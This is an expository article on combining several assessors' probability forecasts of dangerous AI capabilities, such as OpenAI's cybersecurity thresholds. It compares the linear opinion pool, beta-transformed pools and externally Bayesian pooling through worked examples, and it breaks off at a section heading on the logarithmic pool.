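# Combining several assessors' forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities: the linear opinion pool and Bayesian predictive synthesis

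## What is being forecast, by whom, and how a forecast is judged

Forecast combination means turning several probability forecasts of one quantity into a single forecast. Statisticians have worked on it for decades, mostly for weather and economic data. It now has a practical use in AI safety too, because AI developers have committed to act once a model can do certain dangerous things, and they have to prepare before they know whether it can. Several people or teams may each offer a probability, and somebody then has to settle on one forecast and act on it.

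The usual method of combining forecasts is a weighted average, which statisticians call the linear opinion pool. In a newer method, Bayesian predictive synthesis, the decision-maker treats the forecasts as data and learns from them. Comparing the two methods requires some agreement on what is being forecast and what makes one forecast better than another.

### Evaluations and capability thresholds

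A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-protected computer network. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release.

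A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish it from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and from a compute threshold, which concerns the computing power used in training. They would like companies to use risk thresholds to guide where they set capability thresholds, but recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable.

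OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on flaws that nobody knew about) in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when a user supplies only a broad goal. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for that level.

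Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. The two conditions were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Astra, was the first to meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, levels of performance which suggest that a model may have reached the real threshold. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the test results with everything else it knows and judges whether the model has reached it. The panel's verdict can differ from what the test results suggest, so anyone who asks for a forecast has to say whether it is about the indicative threshold or the verdict.

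Assessors also have to specify how the evaluators will run the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. With better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them on repeated attempts. An evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. Two assessors who imagine different scaffolding are also forecasting different quantities, even if they use the same words.

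### A score, a crossing or a date

An assessor is a person, team or model that gives a probability forecast about an evaluation result. That forecast may refer to any of three quantities.

The simplest quantity to forecast is a score. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on one capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest with hidden targets. In August, an assessor's most useful forecast of the November score would have been a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a quantity not yet observed, rather than a single best guess. It might put probability 0.5 on a score below 40%, 0.3 on a score from 40% up to 70%, and 0.2 on anything higher.

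An assessor may instead forecast a crossing, the event that a model's result reaches the capability threshold at a given evaluation. The forecast is then a single probability. Some evaluations already have a yes-or-no result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the two models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Where the threshold is a level on a score, a predictive distribution for the score also gives the probability of a crossing. With the threshold at 70%, the distribution in the last paragraph gives 0.2. But that probability alone does not show how far above or below the threshold the score might fall.

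Forecasters can also predict the date on which a model crosses a capability threshold, which is often what planners most want to know. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* announced that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. By OpenAI's later account, it deployed the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. The date of a crossing can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and the company tightened its controls at once, but the firm verdict came more than three weeks later. A forecast of the crossing date has to specify which of those two days counts.

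Assessors who agree can appear to disagree if they confuse whether a particular model will cross a threshold with when a crossing will happen. Suppose an assessor thinks that each of the next four models has a 0.2 chance of crossing, given that none before it has. The chance that at least one of the four crosses is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. So one person who answers 0.2 and another who answers 0.6 may hold the same view, with the first answering about the next model and the second about all four.

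### The assessors, the decision maker and two running cases

The decision maker is whoever receives the assessors' forecasts and must form a single forecast from them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group comes closest to this role, though it works more with evidence and judgments than with stated probabilities. It does not run the evaluations itself, and it may hear from people who have seen quite different evidence.

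Astra's test results show how much the evidence available to different assessors can vary. In the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, OpenAI published results from Irregular, an outside security lab. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own expert-led tests did produce working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Because the Critical threshold depends on attacks against hardened targets, a careful assessor who had seen only Irregular's results would have given a lower probability of a crossing than one who had seen only OpenAI's, without either making a mistake.

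Two artificial cases isolate the difficulty.

In the event case, two assessors forecast whether a model will cross a threshold at its next evaluation. Assessor 1 puts the probability at 0.2 and Assessor 2 puts it at 0.6. Both were asked the same question and understand it the same way. So far, the decision maker has only these two numbers.

In the score case, the evaluation result is y = s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. One can think of s₁ as how far a model exceeds expectations at finding flaws and s₂ as how far it does so at exploiting them, with zero meaning performance as expected. Assessor 1 sees s₁ and knows only the distribution of s₂, so the correct report is a normal distribution with mean s₁ and variance 1, written N(s₁, 1). Assessor 2 sees only s₂ and correctly reports N(s₂, 1).

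Suppose s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 0.5, so the result is 2, and the threshold is also 2. Assessor 1's distribution gives a crossing probability of 0.31, and Assessor 2's gives 0.07. The model crosses the threshold, even though both assessors reasoned correctly from what they saw and thought a crossing unlikely.

### What makes a forecast good

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated assessor gives a probability of 0.2 on fifty occasions, about ten of them should end in a crossing. Judging calibration requires a long record, because one crossing after a forecast of 0.2 proves very little. This is hard in a field where few thresholds have yet become relevant.

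To check a full distribution, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, use the probability integral transform. This is the assessor's cumulative distribution function F, which gives the probability of a result at or below each value, evaluated at the result that occurred. With y = 2, Assessor 1's value is 0.69 and Assessor 2's is 0.93. Over many evaluations, a calibrated assessor's values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. A smaller variance means that results fall too often near the middle of the forecasts, so the forecasts are wider than their errors warrant. Gneiting and Ranjan call such forecasts overdispersed. If Assessor 1 had reported N(s₁, 4), doubling the standard deviation out of caution, the variance would drop to 0.032, and the interval meant to hold the result half the time would hold it 82% of the time.

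Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose that 30 of 100 evaluations end in a crossing. An assessor who says 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which models to worry about. Another says 0.1 for fifty of the models, of which 5 cross, and 0.5 for the other fifty, of which 25 cross. That assessor is just as well calibrated and much more useful, because their forecasts are sharper overall. Sharpness is the concentration of the forecast itself, so a sharper forecast has probabilities nearer 0 or 1, or a narrower distribution. In the score case, N(0, 2) is a calibrated forecast for someone who has seen neither part, and N(s₁, 1) is a calibrated and sharper forecast for someone who has seen s₁.

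Sharpness is useful only when forecasts are also calibrated, and Gneiting and Ranjan state the general aim as maximal sharpness subject to calibration. One of their examples, adapted to the score case, is an assessor who sees s₁, gets the sign wrong and reports N(−s₁, 1). These forecasts are exactly as sharp as the correct ones, and averaged over many evaluations they reproduce the right overall spread of results. But the result would land more than two standard deviations from the forecast mean 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for a calibrated assessor.

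A scoring rule puts both qualities into one number for each forecast. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better (some authors drop the minus sign, and then higher is better). The continuous ranked probability score measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual result y:

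CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is again better. For a yes-or-no event coded as 1 or 0 the integral shrinks to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, better known as the Brier score. In the event case the two rules give these penalties:

| | Log score, crossing | Log score, no crossing | CRPS, crossing | CRPS, no crossing |
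|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 (0.2) | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Assessor 2 (0.6) | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

In the score case, with y = 2, Assessor 1's logarithmic score is 1.04 and Assessor 2's is 2.04. Their continuous ranked probability scores are 0.33 and 0.99. Assessor 1 scores better under both rules, but only because s₂ happened to be small.

Both rules are proper, so assessors expect their lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 and reports it expects a logarithmic score of 0.67; reporting 0.8 instead raises the expected score to 0.78, which is worse. Both rules also favour sharper forecasts among those that are calibrated. The assessor above who said 0.1 or 0.5 has an average logarithmic score of 0.51 over the hundred evaluations, compared with 0.61 for the one who always said 0.3.

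The squared and logarithmic scores treat surprises differently. If one assessor gives a crossing a chance of 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and the crossing happens, the squared gap is very nearly 1 for both. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 9.2, and an assessor who had said zero would receive an infinite penalty. This sensitivity is probably an advantage for rare and dangerous events, but it also means that one bad miss can outweigh an otherwise good record.

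### The decision maker's question

Gneiting and Ranjan point out that the best way to use several assessors would be to pool their evidence and forecast from all of it. This is usually impossible, because companies keep data confidential and experts often cannot explain where their opinions come from. The alternative is to estimate how probable each result is given the forecasts alone, which depends on how the assessors' evidence is related.

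In the score case, a decision maker who knows the set-up can work out the score exactly, because the mean of each report shows the part that its assessor saw, and the two means add up to 2. A decision maker who does not know the set-up sees only two bell curves centred on 1.5 and 0.5, and has no reason to add the means.

The event case is harder because the same two forecasts, 0.2 and 0.6, can support very different conclusions. If Assessor 2 has seen all of Assessor 1's evidence and more, the decision maker should adopt 0.6. But if both assessors started from the same prior probability and then saw separate evidence, independent given whether the model will cross, the correct odds are the product of their odds divided by the prior odds. With a prior of 0.5, the resulting probability is 0.27. With a prior of 0.1, it is 0.77, higher than either forecast, because each assessor found separate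 evidence that raised the probability above the prior. The decision maker therefore needs to know more than the two figures to justify a single forecast.

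## The linear opinion pool and how it fails

The simplest way to settle two different forecasts is to average them. Suppose that k assessors give cumulative distribution functions F₁, …, Fₖ. The linear opinion pool is

F(y) = w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y),

where the weights are constants, none of them negative, that sum to one. The same formula works for densities and for event probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the rule to Stone (1961), or even to Laplace.

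With equal weights, the pool in the event case is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.4. In the score case, it is the average of two bell curves, centred on 1.5 and 0.5, and its probability of a crossing is 0.19. Most of the pool's merits and failures arise because a decision maker who adopts it behaves like someone who picks one assessor at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then believes that assessor completely.

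### Why people average

Averaging requires no knowledge of where the forecasts came from, and it limits the damage one bad forecast can do, which is valuable when the events are rare and dangerous. If one of two equally weighted assessors gives a crossing a probability of 0.1, the pooled probability is at least 0.05, even if the other assessor has ruled the crossing out. The pool's logarithmic score is therefore never more than ln 2, or about 0.69, worse than the better assessor's.

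Averaging also beats picking an assessor at random. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2024) proves that, under a family of scoring rules that includes the continuous ranked probability score, the pool's penalty never exceeds the weighted average of the assessors' penalties. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) shows that the difference equals a measure of the assessors' disagreement. In the event case, the assessors' average penalty is 0.40 if the model crosses and 0.20 if it does not, while the pool's is 0.36 or 0.16. The gain is 0.04 either way, which equals w₁w₂(0.6 − 0.2)². The pool can still do worse than the best assessor, but the decision maker often does not know who that is.

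The linear pool's most distinctive attraction is the marginalization property, which means that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same answer. Suppose two assessors forecast whether a test score will be below 40%, from 40% up to 70%, or at least 70%. One gives these bands probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the pool gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the decision maker cares only about the 70% threshold, merging the two lower bands first and then averaging 0.2 and 0.6 also gives 0.4 for the top band. The logarithmic opinion pool, which takes a weighted geometric average of the assessors' distributions and rescales it to sum to one, lacks this property. It gives the top band 0.40 if the decision maker pools all three bands, but 0.38 if the lower two are merged first.

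McConway proved in 1981 that when there are three or more outcomes, only a linear pool can have the marginalization property, under the mild condition that the pool gives probability zero to any event to which every assessor gives probability zero. Dietrich and List state a closely related version, which they credit to McConway and to Aczél and Wagner.

The reasoning behind the theorem is short. If merging outcomes never matters, the pooled probability of an event can depend only on the probabilities that the assessors give to that event. Take three outcomes A, B and C. Let x be the list of the assessors' probabilities for A, and y the list for B. Their probabilities for "A or B" are then x + y, and C takes the remainder. Pooled probabilities have to add up, so

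D₍A or B₎(x + y) = D₍A₎(x) + D₍B₎(y),

where each D is the rule that turns a list into a pooled probability for that event. By the mild condition, each D gives zero for a list of zeros. Setting y to zero makes the rule for "A or B" the same as the rule for A, and setting x to zero makes it the same as the rule for B. There is therefore only one rule, with D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only functions that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and the weights must total one because the outcomes together have probability one. Without the mild condition, a rule may include one more term, a fixed distribution that comes from none of the assessors.

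The argument fails with only two outcomes, because each assessor's probabilities for "crossing" and "no crossing" always sum to one, which leaves no probability for C. Many rules then qualify. The theorem therefore supports using the linear pool for a score, but gives no reason to use it when the assessors forecast only whether a model will cross.

Even for scores, the marginalization property has odd consequences. Suppose one assessor gives a model a 0.2 chance of finding a flaw and a 0.2 chance of exploiting one, another gives 0.8 to each, and both treat the two as independent. With equal weights, the pool gives 0.5 to each but 0.34 to both together, whereas independence would imply 0.25. Dietrich and List note that logarithmic pools can also destroy independence, and doubt that a rule should always preserve it. The pooled result is arguably sensible here, because if the decision maker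 does not know which assessor to believe, success at one task is evidence that the more optimistic assessor is right, which makes success at the other more likely.

### Too much spread

Disagreement improves the pool's score, but it also widens the pool's distribution. Let mᵢ and vᵢ be the mean and variance of assessor i's distribution, and let m = Σwᵢmᵢ be the mean of the pool. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For assessor i the mean of the squares is vᵢ + mᵢ², and for the pool it is the weighted average of these. Hence

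variance of the pool = Σwᵢ(vᵢ + mᵢ²) − m² = Σwᵢvᵢ + Σwᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The first term is the assessors' average variance and the second is the disagreement between their means.

In the score case, each assessor's variance is 1. With means of 1.5 and 0.5 and equal weights, the disagreement term is 0.25, so the pool's variance is 1.25. Over many evaluations, s₁ − s₂ has variance 2, so the disagreement term averages 2/4 = 0.5 and the pool's expected variance is 1.5.

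The pool's centre is more accurate than either assessor's. It lies at (s₁ + s₂)/2 and the result is s₁ + s₂, so the error is (s₁ + s₂)/2, with a mean square of 0.5, compared with 1 for a single assessor. Averaging halves the mean squared error but raises the stated variance by half.

| Forecast in the score case | Expected variance | Mean squared error of centre |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence, N(0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
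| One assessor, N(s₁, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both assessors' evidence | 0 | 0 |

Krüger proves that the gap between the last two columns is twice the expected disagreement when the weights are fixed and each forecast's stated variance equals its expected squared error. Here the gap is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The factor is two because disagreement raises the pool's stated variance by 0.5 and lowers its actual squared error by 0.5.

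The problem also affects forecasts that aren't bell curves. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that if two different density forecasts are both calibrated, no weighted average that uses both of them is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved the corresponding result for the probability of an event. Gneiting and Ranjan then proved, in a single theorem covering both kinds of forecast and any number of assessors, that the pool is overdispersed.

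Their proof uses the probability integral transform. The pool's value on each occasion is the weighted average of the assessors' values. If the assessors are calibrated, each one's values have variance 1/12. Averaging these values reduces the variance below 1/12 unless they are perfectly correlated, which for calibrated assessors happens only if their forecasts are identical.

In the score case, Assessor 1's value depends only on s₂ and Assessor 2's only on s₁, so the two values are independent. Their average has a variance of 1/24, half what it should be. The pool's 50% intervals contain the result 75% of the time, and its 90% intervals contain it 99% of the time.

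Gneiting and Ranjan found the same pattern in real forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, which they built from the output of eight weather centres' models. Over 559 test days, the variance for the individual forecasts ranged from 0.067 to 0.074, a little below 1/12. The pool's variance was 0.057, which shows that it was clearly too wide, but it still had a better logarithmic score than any single forecast (2.01, against 2.04 for the best of them).

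Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities is a partial remedy for scores. The decision maker averages the assessors' medians, then does the same for every other quantile. In the score case this gives a normal distribution with the pool's mean and a variance of 1, which is still too wide. Krüger shows that under mild conditions quantile averages of such honest forecasts are too wide on average, but no wider than the linear pool.

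### Agreement from separate evidence

The pool can fail on a yes-or-no event even when the assessors give the same number. Suppose two assessors both start from even odds on whether a model will cross a capability threshold. Each then sees a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the model will cross as if it will not. Each multiplies odds of 1 by 4 and reports a probability of 0.8. The pool also gives 0.8, whatever the weights, but a decision maker with both pieces of evidence would multiply by 4 twice, which gives odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

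Now let evidence of the same strength also point the other way, so that each assessor reports either 0.8 or 0.2. Both assessors are perfectly calibrated. The equally weighted pool is not:

| Reports | How often | Pool | Actual frequency of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| One of each | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The pool's probability averages one half, which is correct because half of the models cross. But it is too low when a crossing is likely and too high when one is unlikely. The pool's expected logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for either assessor alone and 0.37 for someone who combines the evidence correctly. Averaging therefore achieves a little over half of the possible improvement over a single assessor.

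Dietrich and List trace the problem to unanimity, the requirement that a pool adopt any view all the assessors share. They find this compelling when the assessors have all seen the same evidence, but much less so when they have private evidence. If every assessor on a panel has separately moved from a low starting probability to 0.9, the panel has grounds for going above 0.9. For such cases Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the assessors' probabilities, correcting for any evidence they share, and then rescaling. If two assessors start from even odds and separately reach 0.8, the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 16/17.

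Multiplication also gives the wrong answer if the assessors' evidence overlaps. Suppose that both assessors read one report that doubles the odds, and that each also has a private finding that doubles them again. Each still gives odds of 4 to 1 and reports 0.8, but the evidence now contains three doublings, so the right odds are 8 to 1 and the right probability is 0.89. If they saw exactly the same evidence, the right probability is 0.8 and the pool is correct. Satopää and co-authors model this overlap and show that how far an average should be pushed towards 0 or 1 depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that when random error centred on zero distorts otherwise ideal forecasts, averages and other measures of central tendency still fail, under mild conditions, to make full use of the information as the number of forecasts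 grows.

No choice of weights can help, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest report. In the event case with a prior of 0.1 and separate evidence, the right answer was 0.77, but the pool can reach 0.6 at most, and only by ignoring Assessor 1. In the score case every pool gives a crossing a probability between 0.07 and 0.31, although the assessors' evidence together shows that the model will reach the threshold. Suppose a developer has decided to tighten security once the probability of a crossing reaches 0.9. If every assessor says 0.8, no linear pool will ever trigger the decision, however many of them there are and however separate their evidence. (The pool also gives different answers depending on whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling, which is a separate defect.)

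### One weight for every score

An assessor may be good at forecasting only part of the range. A professional exploit writer may know whether a model can attack a hardened system but have little idea how it will do on routine tasks. A constant weight has to apply to all of this person's forecasts.

An exaggerated example shows the problem. Suppose a result is equally likely to be low, middle or high. Assessor 1 can always tell whether it will be low, but cannot separate middle from high. Assessor 2 can always tell whether it will be high, but cannot separate low from middle. When a high result is coming, Assessor 1 gives low, middle and high probabilities of 0, ½ and ½, and Assessor 2 gives them 0, 0 and 1. If Assessor 1 has weight w, the pool gives the high result a probability of 1 − w/2. When a low result is coming, the pool gives it a probability of (1 + w)/2. Raising w therefore improves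 the forecast of low results and worsens the forecast of high ones by the same amount. When a middle result is coming, the pool gives it a probability of ½ whatever the weights are, even though Assessor 1 has ruled out low and Assessor 2 has ruled out high.

The obvious solution is to use weights that vary with the value of the outcome being forecast, though Dietrich and List warn that the combined numbers may then not form a probability distribution. Suppose the decision maker takes Assessor 2's probability for a high result and Assessor 1's for the other two. The three numbers are 0, ½ and 1 when a high result is coming, which sum to 1.5, and 0, ½ and 0 when a middle result is coming, which sum to 0.5. A workable method has to handle sums both above and below 1.

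There is some evidence that varying the weights improves accuracy. Allen and colleagues combined wind-speed forecasts, each a set of simulated values, by sorting the values and giving each rank its own weight. This lets a forecast count for more in some parts of the range than in others. The results were 10–18% more accurate than a linear pool with fitted weights, and 20–30% more accurate than one with equal weights. Part of this gain probably comes from recalibration, which the method also does, so the figures do not isolate the effect of varying the weights.

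### Why the average is hard to beat

All of these failures depend on the assessors being calibrated, and people often are not. Overconfident assessors give distributions that are too narrow, and the extra spread from pooling may correct this. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool has done so well in practice, and they consider the pool useful for combining overconfident experts.

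In the score case, the assessors would have to be severely overconfident to offset the widening from pooling. Both would have to report a standard deviation of about 0.39 instead of 1 for the pool's probability integral transform to have the correct variance of 1/12. Their 90% intervals would then contain the result only 48% of the time. Assessors whose evidence overlaps disagree less, so pooling widens their forecasts less, and milder overconfidence would offset the widening. A decision maker would need to know something about both errors before assuming that they cancel.

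A second defence is that simple averages have a good record. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and describes a "forecast combination puzzle", in which equal weights often beat sophisticated weights that should be better given enough data. In the M4 competition, a large public contest in forecasting time series, an equally weighted average came third for yearly series.

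The usual explanation is that better weights have to be estimated. For single-number forecasts without bias, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1),

where Σ is here the matrix of variances and covariances of the assessors' errors and 1 is a column of ones. With ten assessors that matrix has 55 distinct entries. An estimate from a few past evaluations would be mostly noise, and the resulting weights could easily be worse than equal ones. Krüger adds a condition under which equal weights are the best constant weights even with unlimited data. All the assessors must have the same expected score, and every pair must have the same expected disagreement. With two assessors the second part holds automatically, so equal weights are a sensible default for anyone who has no reason to think that one of them is better.

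However, most of this record concerns single-number forecasts, as Wang and colleagues point out. It is good evidence that an average has an accurate centre, but much weaker evidence about whether the distribution around it has the right width. It is no evidence about how well averaging works when two people both say 0.8 for different reasons. Even if equal weights are the best way to average, they can still leave the errors that come from averaging itself.

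### Recalibrating the pool

If a pool is reliably too wide, the decision maker can correct it afterwards. The beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting introduced for events and Gneiting and Ranjan extended to full distributions, is

G(y) = B₍α,β₎(w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y)),

where B₍α,β₎ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With α = β = 1 the function leaves its input unchanged and the result is the ordinary pool. Larger, equal values push probabilities away from ½ and towards 0 and 1, which narrows the forecast, and unequal values can correct a bias in one direction. For continuous forecasts that together cover the possible results, Gneiting and Ranjan prove that some choice of α and β will always give the probability integral transform a variance of 1/12. The linear pool has no such guarantee.

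For an event, the decision maker applies the same function to the pooled probability p. With α = β = 3, the function is 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵. It turns 0.8 into 0.942, leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.2 into 0.058, so it almost exactly corrects the pool's error in the example with independent evidence. Unlike a weighted average, the transformed probability can lie outside the range of the assessors' reports.

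The beta transformation fixes less in the score case. Setting α and β to 2.5 gives the beta distribution the same spread as the pool's values, which roughly restores calibration over many evaluations. But the median of the transformed forecast is still halfway between the assessors' means. When s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 0.5, the median is 1 but the result is 2, and the transformation lowers the probability of a crossing from 0.19 to 0.07 because it narrows the distribution around the wrong value. The function uses only the average of the probabilities that the assessors assign at or below each value, and adjusting those averages cannot add the two means together. A forecast can therefore be calibrated over many evaluations and still have a large error that someone who understood how the evidence was divided could have removed.

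The decision maker also has to find α and β. Gneiting and Ranjan choose the weights and both parameters together to give the best average logarithmic score on past forecasts whose outcomes are known. Using 500 past cases for the temperatures, they got 1.47 for both α and β, and the logarithmic score on later days improved from 2.01 to 1.96. For daily stock-market returns they had 4,133 past cases, and the repair made almost no difference because the ordinary pool was only slightly too wide.

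Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, tested how combined forecasts perform with less data. They forecast the date of the first hard freeze of autumn, the same kind of quantity as the date of a crossing. In simulations with 1,000 past cases, the beta-transformed pool clearly beat the linear pool when the two sources were about equally informative. With 20 past cases, it overcorrected and its forecasts were too narrow. When one source was much better than the other, every combination they tried with 20 cases did worse than the better source alone.

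They then used real forecasts for 103 places in and around Norway, with 19 past years for each. After they corrected the individual forecasts for known biases, the linear pool did best, with an average penalty of 0.0723. The beta-transformed pool scored 0.0760, which was worse than the 0.0753 from using only the historical distribution of freeze dates. On the uncorrected forecasts, the beta-transformed pool did better than the linear pool, scoring 0.0745 against 0.0837. Even a short record can therefore justify the extra parameters if the original forecasts are badly off.

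Gneiting and Ranjan suggest a simpler correction for expert opinion, which shrinks every assessor's distribution around its own median by a single factor before averaging. This adds only one number to estimate besides the weights, but estimating it still requires some record of resolved forecasts, and the method does not correct the probability of an event. For capability thresholds, nineteen resolved forecasts from the same assessors on comparable evaluations would be a long record. A decision maker with fewer has to choose the correction by judgment. In the example where both assessors say 0.8, α = β = 3 is right if their evidence is independent and α = β = 1 is right if it is the same, so the choice depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

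## Whether pooling and updating can be done in either order

New results often arrive while a panel is still deliberating. If the panel uses the linear pool, its forecast depends on whether the assessors update on the new result before or after the decision maker averages their forecasts.

In the event case, Assessor 1 gives a probability of 0.2 that the model will cross the threshold, and Assessor 2 gives 0.6. Suppose the developer publishes a preliminary test result that is four times as likely if the model will cross the threshold as if it will not, and both assessors accept that figure. Each multiplies their odds by 4. Assessor 1 moves from odds of 1/4 to 1, a probability of 0.5, and Assessor 2 moves from 3/2 to 6, a probability of 0.857. The average is 0.679. A decision maker who averages the forecasts before updating starts from 0.4, which is odds of 2/3. Multiplying by 4 gives odds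 of 8/3, a probability of 0.727. If the developer has promised to tighten security at 0.7, it has to do so when the forecasts are averaged first, but not when they are updated first.

With fixed weights and a yes-or-no event, updating first always changes the forecast less than averaging first does. If the result had been equally strong evidence against the event, the probability would have fallen to 0.166 with updating first and to 0.143 with averaging first.

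### Where the gap comes from

Let ℓ(y) be the probability of the new evidence if the outcome is y, and let fᵢ be assessor i's density. Then mᵢ = ∫ ℓ(y)fᵢ(y) dy is the probability that assessor i gave, in effect, to seeing this evidence. Applying Bayes' rule to the linear pool gives

ℓ(y) Σwᵢfᵢ(y) / Σwⱼmⱼ = Σ (wᵢmᵢ / Σwⱼmⱼ) × (ℓ(y)fᵢ(y) / mᵢ).

The last factor is assessor i's own updated forecast, so the result is still a linear pool of the updated forecasts, but the weights shift towards assessors who gave the evidence a higher probability. In the event case, mᵢ is proportional to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 = 1.6 for Assessor 1 and to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 = 2.8 for Assessor 2. Equal weights become 1.6/4.4 and 2.8/4.4, or 0.364 and 0.636. With these weights, the average of 0.5 and 0.857 is 0.727, the same result as pooling first and then updating.

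A decision maker who updates each assessor's forecast on a result and then averages them with the old weights ignores how well each assessor predicted that result. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, gives an example with two experts on a disease outbreak. Alice gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to no outbreak, a mild one and a severe one, while Bob is certain that it is severe. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice becomes certain that it is mild, so averaging now gives mild and severe a probability of 0.5 each. But Alice had given an outbreak of any kind a probability of only 0.1. Averaging first and then updating takes this into account, and gives a mild outbreak a probability of 0.09.

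Yang also shows that the order makes no difference when all the assessors gave the evidence the same probability in advance. The evidence is then no guide to which of them is more credible, so their weights stay the same. Yang proves that linear pools are the only rules that give the same answer in either order in all such cases, provided the rules also meet two conditions about respecting the assessors' unanimous judgments.

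### The externally Bayesian property

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if the order never matters, whatever the shared evidence. Write T for the rule and f^ℓ for the density that Bayes' rule gives when someone with density f learns evidence with likelihood ℓ. The requirement is

T(f₁^ℓ, …, fₖ^ℓ) = T(f₁, …, fₖ)^ℓ

for every ℓ and every set of forecasts. Everyone must use the same ℓ, so the property covers only evidence whose strength the assessors agree on. They may disagree as much as they like about the outcome.

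Madansky introduced the property in 1964 in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. The idea was that a rational group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. A panel that updates first and then takes a plain average lacks this property. Its pooled forecast before the test result implies that it will move to 0.727 if the result comes in, but it then moves to 0.679. A bookmaker could profit from the difference. The panel would pay about $73 for a bet that returns $100 if the model crosses, with a refund if the test result does not come in. If the result did come in, the panel would sell the bet back for about $68. A small side bet on the test result makes the panel's loss certain whether or not the result comes in. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, report that Russell and co-authors used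 an argument of this kind against rules that lack the property.

There are also more practical reasons to want the order not to matter. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, credit Raiffa with the point that members will otherwise argue about the order to gain influence. In the event case, anyone who wanted tighter security would insist on averaging before the result came out. Faria and Smith also cite Genest's observation that members of an externally Bayesian group need not meet again after the data arrive, because anyone can update the group's old forecast and get what a second meeting would have produced. That would be useful to a developer whose evaluators publish results every few days.

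### The logarithmic pool

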